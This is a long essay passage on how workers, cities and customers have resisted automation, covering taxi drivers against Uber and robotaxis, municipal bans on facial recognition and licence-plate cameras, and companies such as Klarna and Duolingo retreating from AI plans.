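A licensing law binds every company operating in the state, including those that have never bargained with a union. It doesn't expire unless legislators add an end date, and a profession doesn't have to keep threatening to strike to keep it. But an Illinois law doesn't apply in Utah, and the legislature that passed the law can change it. As Utah showed, a state may not need to repeal a rule if it has already given an agency the power to waive it.

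Licensing laws also depend more than union contracts do on evidence about what AI can do. Actors can bargain for human performers because they want the work, and a studio may agree to avoid a strike. Doctors can't publicly defend their monopoly that way, because it is justified as protecting patients. If Utah's system makes serious mistakes, doctors elsewhere will have a strong argument for keeping the rule. If the system renews prescriptions as safely as doctors do, and for a few dollars, doctors will have to explain why patients should still wait for an appointment.

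## Taxi drivers against ride-hailing and driverless cars

When Uber appeared in 2009 with an app for ordering a car, the taxi business looked hard to break into. Taxi drivers, like doctors and lawyers, worked under a licence that kept others out of the trade, and many cities also limited the number of taxis. In New York every yellow cab needed a medallion, a permit that its owner could sell or borrow against, and there were only about 13,500 of them. City officials set the fares and knew the trade well. Drivers who felt threatened could also block the streets.

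This protection had weaknesses. The cap made medallions valuable by making cabs scarce, so passengers who couldn't find a cab had little reason to defend the system. Many drivers rented their cabs by the shift and could switch to Uber without losing an investment. Strikes could also backfire because stranded passengers, unlike shipping lines during a dock strike, had an alternative in ride-hailing apps. When London's cab drivers blocked the streets in June 2014, Uber claimed an 850% rise in new sign-ups.

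### Launching first

Ride-hailing software replaced the dispatcher and the fixed fare but kept the human driver. In most American cities, Uber's cheapest service, UberX, used ordinary people driving their own cars without a commercial licence. Thelen (2018), in *Regulating Uber*, describes how Uber started with high-end cars in many countries, then added the cheap service without asking permission and dealt with the authorities afterwards.

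*Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for two groups that campaign for workers, calls Pennsylvania the starkest American example. Philadelphia's regulators ordered rides through the app, then ticketed the drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to pay the fines and blocked requests from people and internet addresses it linked to the regulators. Ten months after launch, the service was still illegal but had more than 12,000 drivers in the city. The state's utilities commission sought $11.3 million for over 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million, less than $30 a violation.

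By the time a city tried to enforce its rules, many riders and drivers stood to lose from enforcement, and Uber could reach them all through its app. In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, planned to cap the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "De Blasio" option to the app that showed 25-minute waits, and he dropped the plan within a week. Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call this "surrogate representation", in which customers and drivers had no independent power and had influence only when a company wanted the same thing they did. Drivers gained less than customers did.

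*Uber Über Regulation*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that 77.5% of them approved ride-hailing, although established taxi interests made approval somewhat less likely. When a city council resisted, the companies asked the state legislature to overrule it, a tactic known as preemption. Taxi owners, taxi drivers and disabled passengers often knew their councillors but rarely had lobbyists in the state capital, while Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. States could also declare that ride-hailing drivers weren't employees. Employing them would have added an estimated 30% to the companies' operating costs.

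Borkholder and colleagues count 41 states that, within about four years, took away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Mobility Lab cites 40, of which 33 fully preempted local rules. In Oregon, a preemption bill failed after the public learned that Uber had used software to evade Portland's inspectors.

### The vote in Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to have their fingerprints checked, as taxi drivers already had to. Uber and Lyft backed a petition that forced a referendum on weaker rules. They spent $8.6 million on the campaign and said they would leave Austin if they lost. On 7 May 2016 they lost by 48,673 votes to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016) put turnout at about 17%. Both companies stopped service in the city two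 days after the vote.

Smaller companies that accepted the fingerprint rule, including a nonprofit called RideAustin, took their place. Residents could therefore have both ride-hailing and the rule they had voted for, although the companies that left had argued that with fingerprinting there would be too few drivers to meet demand.

The day after the vote, Republican state senator Charles Schwertner called for the state to stop cities from regulating this way, as the Los Angeles Times' *Uber and Lyft halt service in Austin, Texas* (2016) reported. A year later the legislature passed House Bill 100, which replaced local rules with a state permit costing $5,000 a year. The law ended Austin's fingerprint checks, its limits on surge pricing and its ban on driving more than 12 hours in 24, but still required a criminal background check. Taxis in most Texas cities remained under local caps and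 fare rules, according to The Texas Tribune.

Uber and Lyft returned when Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on 29 May 2017. RideAustin provided 59,000 rides in the week before their return and 22,000 in the week beginning 4 June. Lobbying disclosures show that Uber and Lyft spent at most $2.3 million in Texas in the first half of 2017, about a quarter of what they had spent on the referendum they lost.

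In Austin, most people who voted sided with the council, but Uber and Lyft got their way because the state could cancel the result. Popularity with customers therefore doesn't fully explain why ride-hailing won there. RideAustin's customers did leave quickly once they had a choice, though Uber and Lyft were also offering discounts. In terms of the five conditions, opponents had organized and won, but their victory didn't bind the legislature.

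### New York's medallions and its later cap

New York City required Uber drivers to be licensed, but its cap on taxi medallions didn't apply to their cars. A medallion sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and for around $200,000 by 2018. The price would probably have fallen somewhat even without Uber, because lenders had inflated it with loans that many drivers had little chance of repaying. A driver who had bought near the peak could owe several times what the medallion was now worth.

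In August 2018, three years after de Blasio dropped his first plan, the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. By then traffic was worse and several drivers had killed themselves. Many Uber drivers also supported the cap, because every additional car meant fewer fares for the rest. The city could act because the 2017 state law that legalized ride-hailing elsewhere in the state did not change the city's powers.

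The cap came too late for medallion owners. About 80,000 ride-hailing cars were already working in the city, and their drivers could continue. The cap mainly protected existing licence holders, including those who had taken business from the yellow cabs, and it didn't restore medallion prices.

### Where taxis held out for longer

Both Germany and the United States regulated taxis heavily before Uber arrived, so strict rules can't explain why Uber did so much worse in Germany. Thelen attributes the difference mainly to the German taxi association, which quickly made the dispute national and took it to court before Uber had many customers. Judges and officials were then considering whether Uber had broken the law, and the company had few riders to mobilize. German unions hardly took part. Uber later expanded in Germany by working with licensed hire-car firms.

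In Sweden the dispute was about tax. Taxi companies, unions and the tax authorities argued that Uber drivers who didn't declare their income were cheating everyone who paid for the welfare state. This argument appealed to Swedes as taxpayers, whereas Uber's campaigns in the United States had appealed to people as customers. Sweden eventually barred Uber's cheap service with unlicensed drivers but changed its taxi rules so that the company could continue with licensed ones.

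South Korea's taxi drivers defeated Tada, a ride-hailing service that already had more than a million users. Tada launched in 2018 and offered rides in 11-seat vans under a legal exception that let companies rent out such vans with a driver. Taxi drivers held mass protests, and one burned himself to death. In February 2020 a Seoul court acquitted Tada's executives of running an illegal taxi business. The National Assembly closed the exception two weeks later, shortly before a general election, and Tada ended its van service in April.

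Tada was popular, as Uber was in Austin, but no higher legislature could overrule South Korea's National Assembly. The country also had roughly a quarter of a million taxi drivers, whose votes mattered to members of both main parties. The drivers kept their jobs but lost some control over their work. Most now find passengers through an app run by the technology company Kakao, whose software decides which driver to offer a fare.

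### Driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In June it operated in ten cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Early in the year it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Zoox and May Mobility run smaller services.

The outcome of a dispute over robotaxis depends heavily on what state law already allows. In the same session that passed House Bill 100, Texas legislators allowed cars to drive with no one inside and barred cities from regulating such cars. Florida passed a similar law in 2019. According to Newmoney.gr, public employees in Florida are trying to keep driverless vehicles out, but city councils there can't ban the vehicles. Uber customers in Austin have been able to get a Waymo through the app since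 2025.

California state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate. The Los Angeles Times' *California’s Teamsters call for Waymo ban* (2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union with 250,000 members in the state, asked one of these agencies in February to suspend Waymo's licence. The union also wants a law requiring a human operator in every autonomous delivery vehicle. Governor Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks.

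Unions have done better where driverless cars are still illegal. New York State requires a driver behind the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan in February because, her office said, it lacked support. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that self-driving cars were deeply unpopular in a poll and that a drivers' petition to ban them had more than 20,000 signatures. Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026) reports that the two companies then disclosed over $15 million in state lobbying for the first half of the year. Most of that lobbying seems to have been about car insurance, since an Uber-backed group campaigning for an insurance overhaul reported $12.7 million.

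Massachusetts has no law authorizing driverless cars either. Its governor's office planned to authorize them in an economic development bill but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after meeting labour leaders, according to *Boston Globe* reporting cited in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). The groups at the meeting included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Voters had given ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize in 2024. Boston and Cambridge councillors have also debated robotaxis, but Waymo needs the state's permission first. State legislators are still considering other bills that would grant it.

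Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) claims that legalization bills failed in every state where legislators introduced them that year, and lists seven states. The union was campaigning against a similar bill in Washington, D.C., so it had an interest in making the opposition look unstoppable. Even if the list is complete, companies can try again next year, and Waymo has lobbied in New York since at least 2019.

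No federal law has settled whether robotaxis may operate without a human on board. In October 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* (Aued, 2026) still described cities and states as filling a void left by the federal government. A national law could legalize robotaxis in New York and Massachusetts, or it could require a human in every vehicle.

### A person in the driver's seat

In September 2026, some Minneapolis council members proposed requiring every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver who is within reach of the controls and paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles", according to Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*.

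Arithmetic supports Waymo's description. If the monitor earns $16 an hour and the car completes two trips an hour, each trip costs $8 in wages, about the same as with a driver on the same pay. The company must also pay for the sensors and computers. Requiring a monitor therefore removes most of the saving, like the dockworkers' rule of one operator per crane. It would protect jobs more than it would protect the drivers' role, because the car would make nearly all the decisions.

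A state can also override a city rule of this kind. In 2024 Uber and Lyft threatened to leave Minneapolis over its minimum pay for drivers, and Minnesota's legislature replaced the city's rates with lower ones.

The Transport Workers Union's veto in Columbus, Ohio, is harder for a legislature to undo, but it covers only the transit authority's own services, so it couldn't stop a private company from running robotaxis in the city. The union's president, John Samuelsen, says he doesn't oppose all new technology and supports systems that help drivers avoid collisions.

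### Will a popular service win again?

Waymo would find it hard to launch illegally, as Uber first did. An inspector can't easily tell an UberX from any other private car, but anyone can see that a car has no driver. Waymo would also be risking its own expensive fleet, whereas Uber's drivers owned their cars. In states that require a driver, Waymo has instead asked for permission, so unions can win by stopping a bill. In Texas or Florida, where driverless cars are already legal, unions would have to get a bill passed to stop them.

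Waymo also lacks the support of drivers, whom Uber could bring to council hearings along with its riders. Many of those drivers now oppose robotaxis. In Atlanta, their union says Waymo is already lowering their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). The drivers have more political influence than the medallion owners had, at least in some places. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, joined taxi drivers in a 2021 hunger strike for relief from their medallion debts, and their union later helped elect him (The Independent, *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City*).

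But Waymo can still win over riders. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that even a service outside New York City would have helped it "grow more fans", according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). Some potential customers have a stronger reason than price to want the service. At a Cambridge hearing in October 2026, the city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, said driverless cars were a key to independence for people whose disabilities affect their ability to drive. She added that human drivers sometimes discriminate against disabled passengers, according to Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026).

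Safety could help either side. According to Waymo's own figures, from nearly 200 million miles of driving, its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers in the same places, and one-tenth as many that cause serious injury or death. That is enough driving to compare injuries, but not deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only two or three fatal crashes over that distance.

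Good average safety figures also don't protect a company from the effect of a single bad accident. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said it had withheld footage, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business a year later. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin, including at least four times after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *AV Snub*. In the Santa Monica collision that prompted the Teamsters' request, a Waymo braked from 17 miles an hour to 6 before it hit a child, who was unhurt. Waymo used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

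If Waymo's figures hold up, unions will find it harder to defend a ban as a safety measure and will have to ask the public to accept more injuries in order to protect jobs. In 2014, taxi owners asked passengers to accept only longer waits and higher fares. Drivers will also gain little from striking in cities where robotaxis already run, because their passengers would switch to Waymo.

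## City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors banned the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces and returns the most likely matches. As with protests over automated decisions in welfare and schools, people objected as citizens whom a decision might harm rather than as workers.

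ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* credits San Francisco's ban to a coalition of groups working for civil rights, racial justice, immigrants, LGBTQ people and the homeless. Supervisor Aaron Peskin sponsored the law, and Brian Hofer, who runs the nonprofit Secure Justice, helped write it. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the law to the false arrest of Denise Green, whose car a licence-plate reader had mistaken for a stolen one.

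Opponents of the technology often cite a 2018 study that found error rates of up to 35% for darker-skinned women, as ID Tech reports. The study tested software that guessed whether a face was male or female, a different task from matching a face to a name, so the figure doesn't show how often police searches go wrong. The best-known wrongful arrest came after San Francisco's vote, in January 2020, when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft because software had wrongly matched him to a man on a shop's security video.

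The ban made little difference to San Francisco's police at first. Kaste (2019), in *San Francisco Is First U.S. City To Ban Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that they had tried a system and given it up because it wasn't much good. They weren't very attached to it, like the farmers who left their threshing machines out for the rioters.

Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda soon passed their own bans. The City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) cites San Francisco's ban as a precedent, although San Francisco had modelled the rest of its surveillance law on Berkeley's.

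### What San Francisco's ban covers

The June 2019 text of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information that came from it. If the ban didn't cover that information, the police could ask somebody else to run a search.

The ban exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, and the district attorney and sheriff could claim an exemption for investigations. It didn't apply to businesses or private individuals, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted. Departments could keep a match they hadn't asked for if they recorded it in an annual report.

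The supervisors removed a clause that would have made knowing violations a crime. Instead, anyone could sue the city after giving it 30 days' notice, and the city would pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. A court could order the city to obey the law but couldn't fine it under this provision.

In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors amended the city's ban, partly so that city employees could use phones and other devices with built-in face recognition. The amendment also barred lawsuits over any violation that the city corrected within 30 days of being notified. The 30-day window makes sense for missing paperwork, but a face search takes minutes and nobody can undo it. If a promise to stop counts as a correction, the police can break the ban with little risk of being sued.

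### Searches by other agencies

In January 2021, The Markup reported that police in cities with bans thought they could still use facial recognition. In 2024, the *Washington Post* found that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the ban. Some requests went to police in neighbouring Daly City and others to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which serves law enforcement across the region. Biometric Update reported that none produced a successful match. Police in Austin, which also had a ban, had made 13 such requests.

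San Francisco's police later admitted getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

Six searches in about five years is very few for a large city, and the ban may have stopped most of the use that would otherwise have occurred. But the count includes only searches that left a record, and an officer who phones a friend in another department may leave none. Under the exception for unsolicited matches, an officer can also circulate a photograph, ask if anyone recognizes the person, and later say he never requested a face search.

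Such cases have been slow to become public. After the *San Francisco Chronicle* raised doubts about police compliance in September 2020, the digital-rights group EFF had to ask the city's open-records body to make the police department search properly for its records.

### Bans that legislators weakened

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that the police had used it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*. In July 2022, with violent crime at a level not seen since Hurricane Katrina, the council voted 4–2 to let police use the software in investigations, SDM reported. The 2022 ordinance, which remains in force, forbids police to use it as a general surveillance tool.

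Virginia made a similar change. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature, and a year later it allowed a list of investigative uses with software that had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests. It still forbids live surveillance, in which software identifies people as they walk past a camera.

San Francisco kept its ban but weakened the surveillance law around it. The police used to need a majority vote of the supervisors before they could use a new surveillance technology. Proposition E, which voters approved in March 2024, lets them use one for a year before they ask for approval. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, they can then continue unless a majority of the supervisors votes to stop them.

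Milwaukee's ban would be easier still to reverse, because it is a police chief's directive that a later chief could withdraw alone. The chief announced it in February 2026, the day after a public hearing with several hours of comment. The city's police union objected that the department was removing a critical tool, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. Unions on the docks and in Hollywood fought to keep machines out, but Milwaukee's officers wanted to keep the technology, so opponents of police software can't expect the officers who use it to strike against it.

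### A private camera network

The 2022 rules in New Orleans applied to the police, but the city's most powerful system belonged to Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. The nonprofit has about 5,000 cameras, and *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) counts more than 200 with facial recognition. Lagarde kept a watch list, and the system alerted officers when a camera recognized someone on it. The network had no contract with the police department, though it had permission to put cameras on city property.

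These alerts played a part in dozens of arrests over about two years before the *Washington Post* exposed the arrangement in May 2025. An ACLU lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance allowed some facial recognition but not live recognition by an outside party. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had suspended the alerts that April, and she then asked the council to legalize them. According to another Biometric Update report, she cited a terrorist attack on Bourbon Street and the escape of ten prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA had tracked. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council delayed its decision in September. The council later declined to authorize the system.

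The suspension seems to have been incomplete. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. They show that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of people they wanted him to find. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, infers that this has probably continued, but he has no records from after that month. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search wasn't a "use" of facial recognition.

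San Francisco's wording would have ruled out that defence, since it forbids obtaining the results as well as running the search. But better wording wouldn't have exposed the arrangement, because the people with the strongest reason to challenge it were those the police had arrested, and nobody told them the software had been involved. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose every face search to the defendant would give defence lawyers the information and a motive to use it.

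### Who can enforce a ban

In San Francisco, outsiders can at least go to court, but they have had little success. In 2020 EFF and the ACLU sued over police use of a business district's cameras to watch protests after the murder of George Floyd. They lost both the case and the appeal, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In 2024 Secure Justice sued over the outside face searches and 42 alleged failures to follow the law's approval process. That case was still pending in autumn 2025.

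To discourage such suits, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to stop the city from paying the legal fees of people who won them. Dorsey said that the law encouraged baseless suits and that Hofer, who had helped write it, now stood to profit from it. Hofer's position is awkward, but plaintiffs can win only a court order, not damages, so they need some other way to pay a lawyer. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) points out that the remaining enforcers would be the district attorney, who works with the police, and the city attorney, who defends them.

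### Companies and substitutes

For a while, some suppliers limited sales themselves. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police until Congress regulated the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. But police could still buy from companies that had made no such commitments, such as Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet. Oklahoma City approved a purchase in 2025 after its staff contacted three vendors and found that only Clearview met their requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton*.

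The European Union's AI Act forbids companies to build face databases through untargeted copying of images from the internet or security cameras. Since February 2025 it has also prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. To use these exceptions, police need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority, though in an emergency they can apply for approval afterwards. Police can still use facial recognition to search recorded footage under certain conditions. Each member state decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a police force may face a much lighter penalty than a company.

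A ban on one technique also leaves police free to use another that does much the same job. In August 2026 San Francisco's police began a three-year, $198,000 contract for BriefCam, software that searches and condenses hours of video. Their version has no facial recognition, but Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* reports that it can still follow a person through footage by other physical traits. The city's ban defines the forbidden technology as software that identifies people by their faces, so it doesn't cover software that follows them by height or clothing.

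### The campaign against licence-plate cameras

Automatic licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate number, place and time in a database that police can search. The company Flock Safety sells the readers to police, universities, shops and homeowners' associations. In 2025 and 2026, the main issue in dozens of local disputes about the readers was who else could search the data.

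Police in Lynnwood, Washington, had assured the city council that nobody would use the city's Flock cameras for immigration enforcement. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights then found that two out-of-state sheriff's offices had searched the city's data and listed "immigration" as the reason. The city paused the system five months after it started, and the council unanimously cancelled the contract in February 2026, according to My Lynnwood News' *Lynnwood City Council cancels Flock camera contract*. The council in Ithaca, New York, voted to end its Flock contract in March. WSKG's *Ithaca Common Council votes to end contract with Flock Safety* (2026) describes concern there about a clause that let Flock share footage when it believed in good faith that sharing was reasonably necessary.

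The campaign against Flock's license plate readers also succeeded in more conservative places. Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 in August to stop using them (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). In Wylie, Texas, the council voted 7–0 against renewal after a petition gathered just over 700 signatures. The petition's organizer told CBS News that he thought the cameras were useful but wanted to know who was searching for whom (*Wylie to remove Flock license plate reader cameras*).

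The campaigners had an advantage partly because searches leave a log. A council can also end a contract by stopping payment, without suing anyone. Expiry dates, which weaken union contracts, helped the campaigners because the police in Fort Wayne and Wylie needed a new vote when their contracts expired.

San Diego's surveillance law similarly lets its council reconsider surveillance technologies every year. In mid-2026 a majority voted to keep the city's Flock license plate readers. Then it emerged that the police had used them in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. On 16 November the council unanimously withdrew authorization for the readers. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the cameras will stay up until the city and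 Flock agree on their removal, because they share equipment with streetlights under another company's contract. The council renewed approval for dozens of other surveillance technologies.

San Diego's police say their 500 cameras have helped to solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. These totals don't show how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. San Francisco's police credit their license plate readers with a historic fall in crime since 2024, but crime fell in many American cities over those years. Measuring the cameras' effect would require comparing similar places or cases with and without them. The evidence on facial recognition is no better. The arrests in New Orleans suggest that it can find people, but they don't show whether it reduced crime or how often it picked out the wrong person.

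Some cities have dropped Flock without giving up plate readers. Denver's mayor proposed replacing it with Axon, another police supplier, according to CBS News' *Flock camera contract cancelled in Northern Colorado town*. Albany, California, went further and turned down a smaller replacement system from Motorola (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). Fort Collins, Colorado, barred any new technology of this kind until it had finished a general surveillance policy. These broader decisions are more likely to last, because the police can't restore the same capability by changing suppliers.

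A city's restrictions don't bind neighbouring agencies. The sheriff of the county around Ithaca, for example, has his own Flock contract. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a police audit found 299 improper plate searches over about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies. The searches came through the same regional intelligence centre that had run face searches for the city's police. This time the police discovered the breach in their own records and cut off the centre's access. San Francisco kept its cameras, but in September it shortened the period for which police can search the data from 12 months to 30 days.

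## Customers who refused automated service

Customers can resist automation without a union or a council vote by taking their money elsewhere. Between 2023 and 2025 several well-known companies brought back human staff or apologized for their AI plans. A company may bring people back because customers are leaving, because the software works badly, or because a union is fighting the job cuts. Only the first is a consumer backlash, so these cases don't necessarily show that customers won't accept machines, although people often cite them as proof. Bad software delays automation only until somebody improves it, and a union's success depends more on its members' leverage than on what customers want.

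### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024, it announced that its AI assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats after one month, the equivalent of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 (Klarna, 2024).

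In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. The change was much smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new workforce then consisted of two freelance agents, and that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left. The company had also never relied on software alone. Several thousand people were still working in its customer service, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*.

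Siemiatkowski told investors that by November 2025 Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The trade publication CX Dive quotes an analyst who said customers had complained of generic answers and couldn't get help with complicated problems. Klarna said satisfaction had never dropped. Both could be right, since most questions are simple and an average can hide a minority of angry customers. Klarna's active users still rose by 32% in a year, to 114 million, so there was no exodus. Its quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million, but fell by about 10% per user.

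Klarna fixed its poor service on harder questions by adding a few people while it continued to automate. Its workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to 3,000 by early 2026, and Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November 2026 the company announced a new assistant that shops, books restaurants and drafts emails for users (Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*).

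### A bank's voice bot and a drive-through

Commonwealth Bank of Australia did withdraw job cuts. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a voice bot would take over the work, as reported in American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank expected the bot to save its staff 2,000 calls a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). (Even the target looks thin. It comes to about nine calls a day for each of the 45 jobs.)

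Call staff could see this happening. Managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on calls, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. It let the 45 workers choose whether to stay, move to another job in the bank, or leave.

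The union deserves credit for this, but its case would have been much weaker if the bot had removed the calls as planned. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Customers contributed only by continuing to ring, and a call centre on overtime clearly still needs people to answer the phones.

McDonald's gave up its automated drive-through without any union involvement. From 2021 it tested an IBM system that took spoken orders at more than 100 restaurants. Ivanova recounts that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July. Errors like these are the most likely reason, but McDonald's did not confirm it and declined to comment on the system's accuracy, according to ABC News' *McDonald's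 is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

McDonald's remained interested in automated ordering, and in the memo, which Restaurant Business obtained, it promised a decision on "a future voice ordering solution" by the end of the year. In March 2025 the company told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was equipping restaurants for AI drive-throughs with Google Cloud's help. Taco Bell had announced an expansion of its own system within weeks of the memo, as Fortune (2024) reported, and had voice ordering in more than 500 restaurants a year later. It then said it was reconsidering where to use the technology, after complaints about errors and a prank order for 18,000 cups of water. Pranks like this are an easy form of resistance, but they also help developers find what to fix.

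### Shops that took out self-checkouts

Booths, an upmarket supermarket chain in northern England, is the closest example of a company giving way to its customers. In November 2023 it decided to remove self-checkouts from all but two of its 28 stores, according to BBC's *Self-service*. Its managing director, Nigel Murray, said customers preferred to be served by staff. The chain had installed the machines six years earlier, partly to control its wage bill, but shoppers buying alcohol still had to wait for an employee to check their age, as ITV News' *Booths supermarket scrapping self-checkouts to 'double down' on customer service* (2023) reported.

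Booths' customers had complained, but the company didn't say that they had left. It also sells itself on service, so cashiers are part of what its shoppers pay for. The larger chains moved towards self-service instead. In 2022, 230,000 people signed a petition against Tesco's replacement of staffed tills, according to Retail Gazette's *Rage against the machine*. A year later, Reuters' *UK Supermarket Booths To Scrap Most Self-Service Tills* reported that Tesco and Sainsbury's had opened thousands of self-checkouts and greatly reduced the number of staffed tills.

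The US discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkouts from about 12,000 stores in 2024, mainly because of theft, which had little to do with whether honest customers liked the machines. Better cameras could reduce theft enough to make the machines profitable again.

### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning app Duolingo, announced that the company would be "AI-first". It would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, and a team could hire only if it couldn't automate more of its work. CX Dive reported that users said on social media they would boycott the app. In August von Ahn told investors that his remarks were the reason daily users had grown by only 40% in a year, the bottom of the company's forecast range of 40% to 45%.

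Duolingo is one of the few companies to have admitted that it lost customers because of hostility to AI, and the loss can be roughly estimated. If growth would have reached 45% without the memo, Duolingo had about 3% fewer daily users as a result of it.

In response, the company stopped posting edgy jokes on social media, according to bdtechtube's *The backlash against Duolingo going ‘AI-first’ didn’t even matter* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Von Ahn told the *New York Times* he hadn't given enough context and that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee. That assurance did not cover the contractors, whom the memo had proposed to replace, and the company kept using AI to make its courses.

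Growth in daily users later fell to 21% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CX Dive. Lasting damage from the memo could explain some of the slowdown, but Duolingo had also become much bigger, its marketing was blander, and people could now practise a language with a general-purpose chatbot. By then its shares had lost roughly 80% of their peak value, The Next Web reported. Investors may have worried that customers would learn from AI directly, which would be almost the opposite of a backlash against AI.

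### What people say and what they choose

The research company Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. About half said they would consider switching to a competitor over it, but the growth at Klarna and Duolingo suggests that far fewer people actually switch.

Self-checkout use is an imperfect measure of what shoppers prefer, because the supermarket decides how many staffed tills to open. As much as 80% of sales in a typical British supermarket go through self-checkouts, according to Altavia Watch. But a shopper who uses one to avoid a ten-minute queue for the only cashier might well choose the cashier if both queues were the same length.

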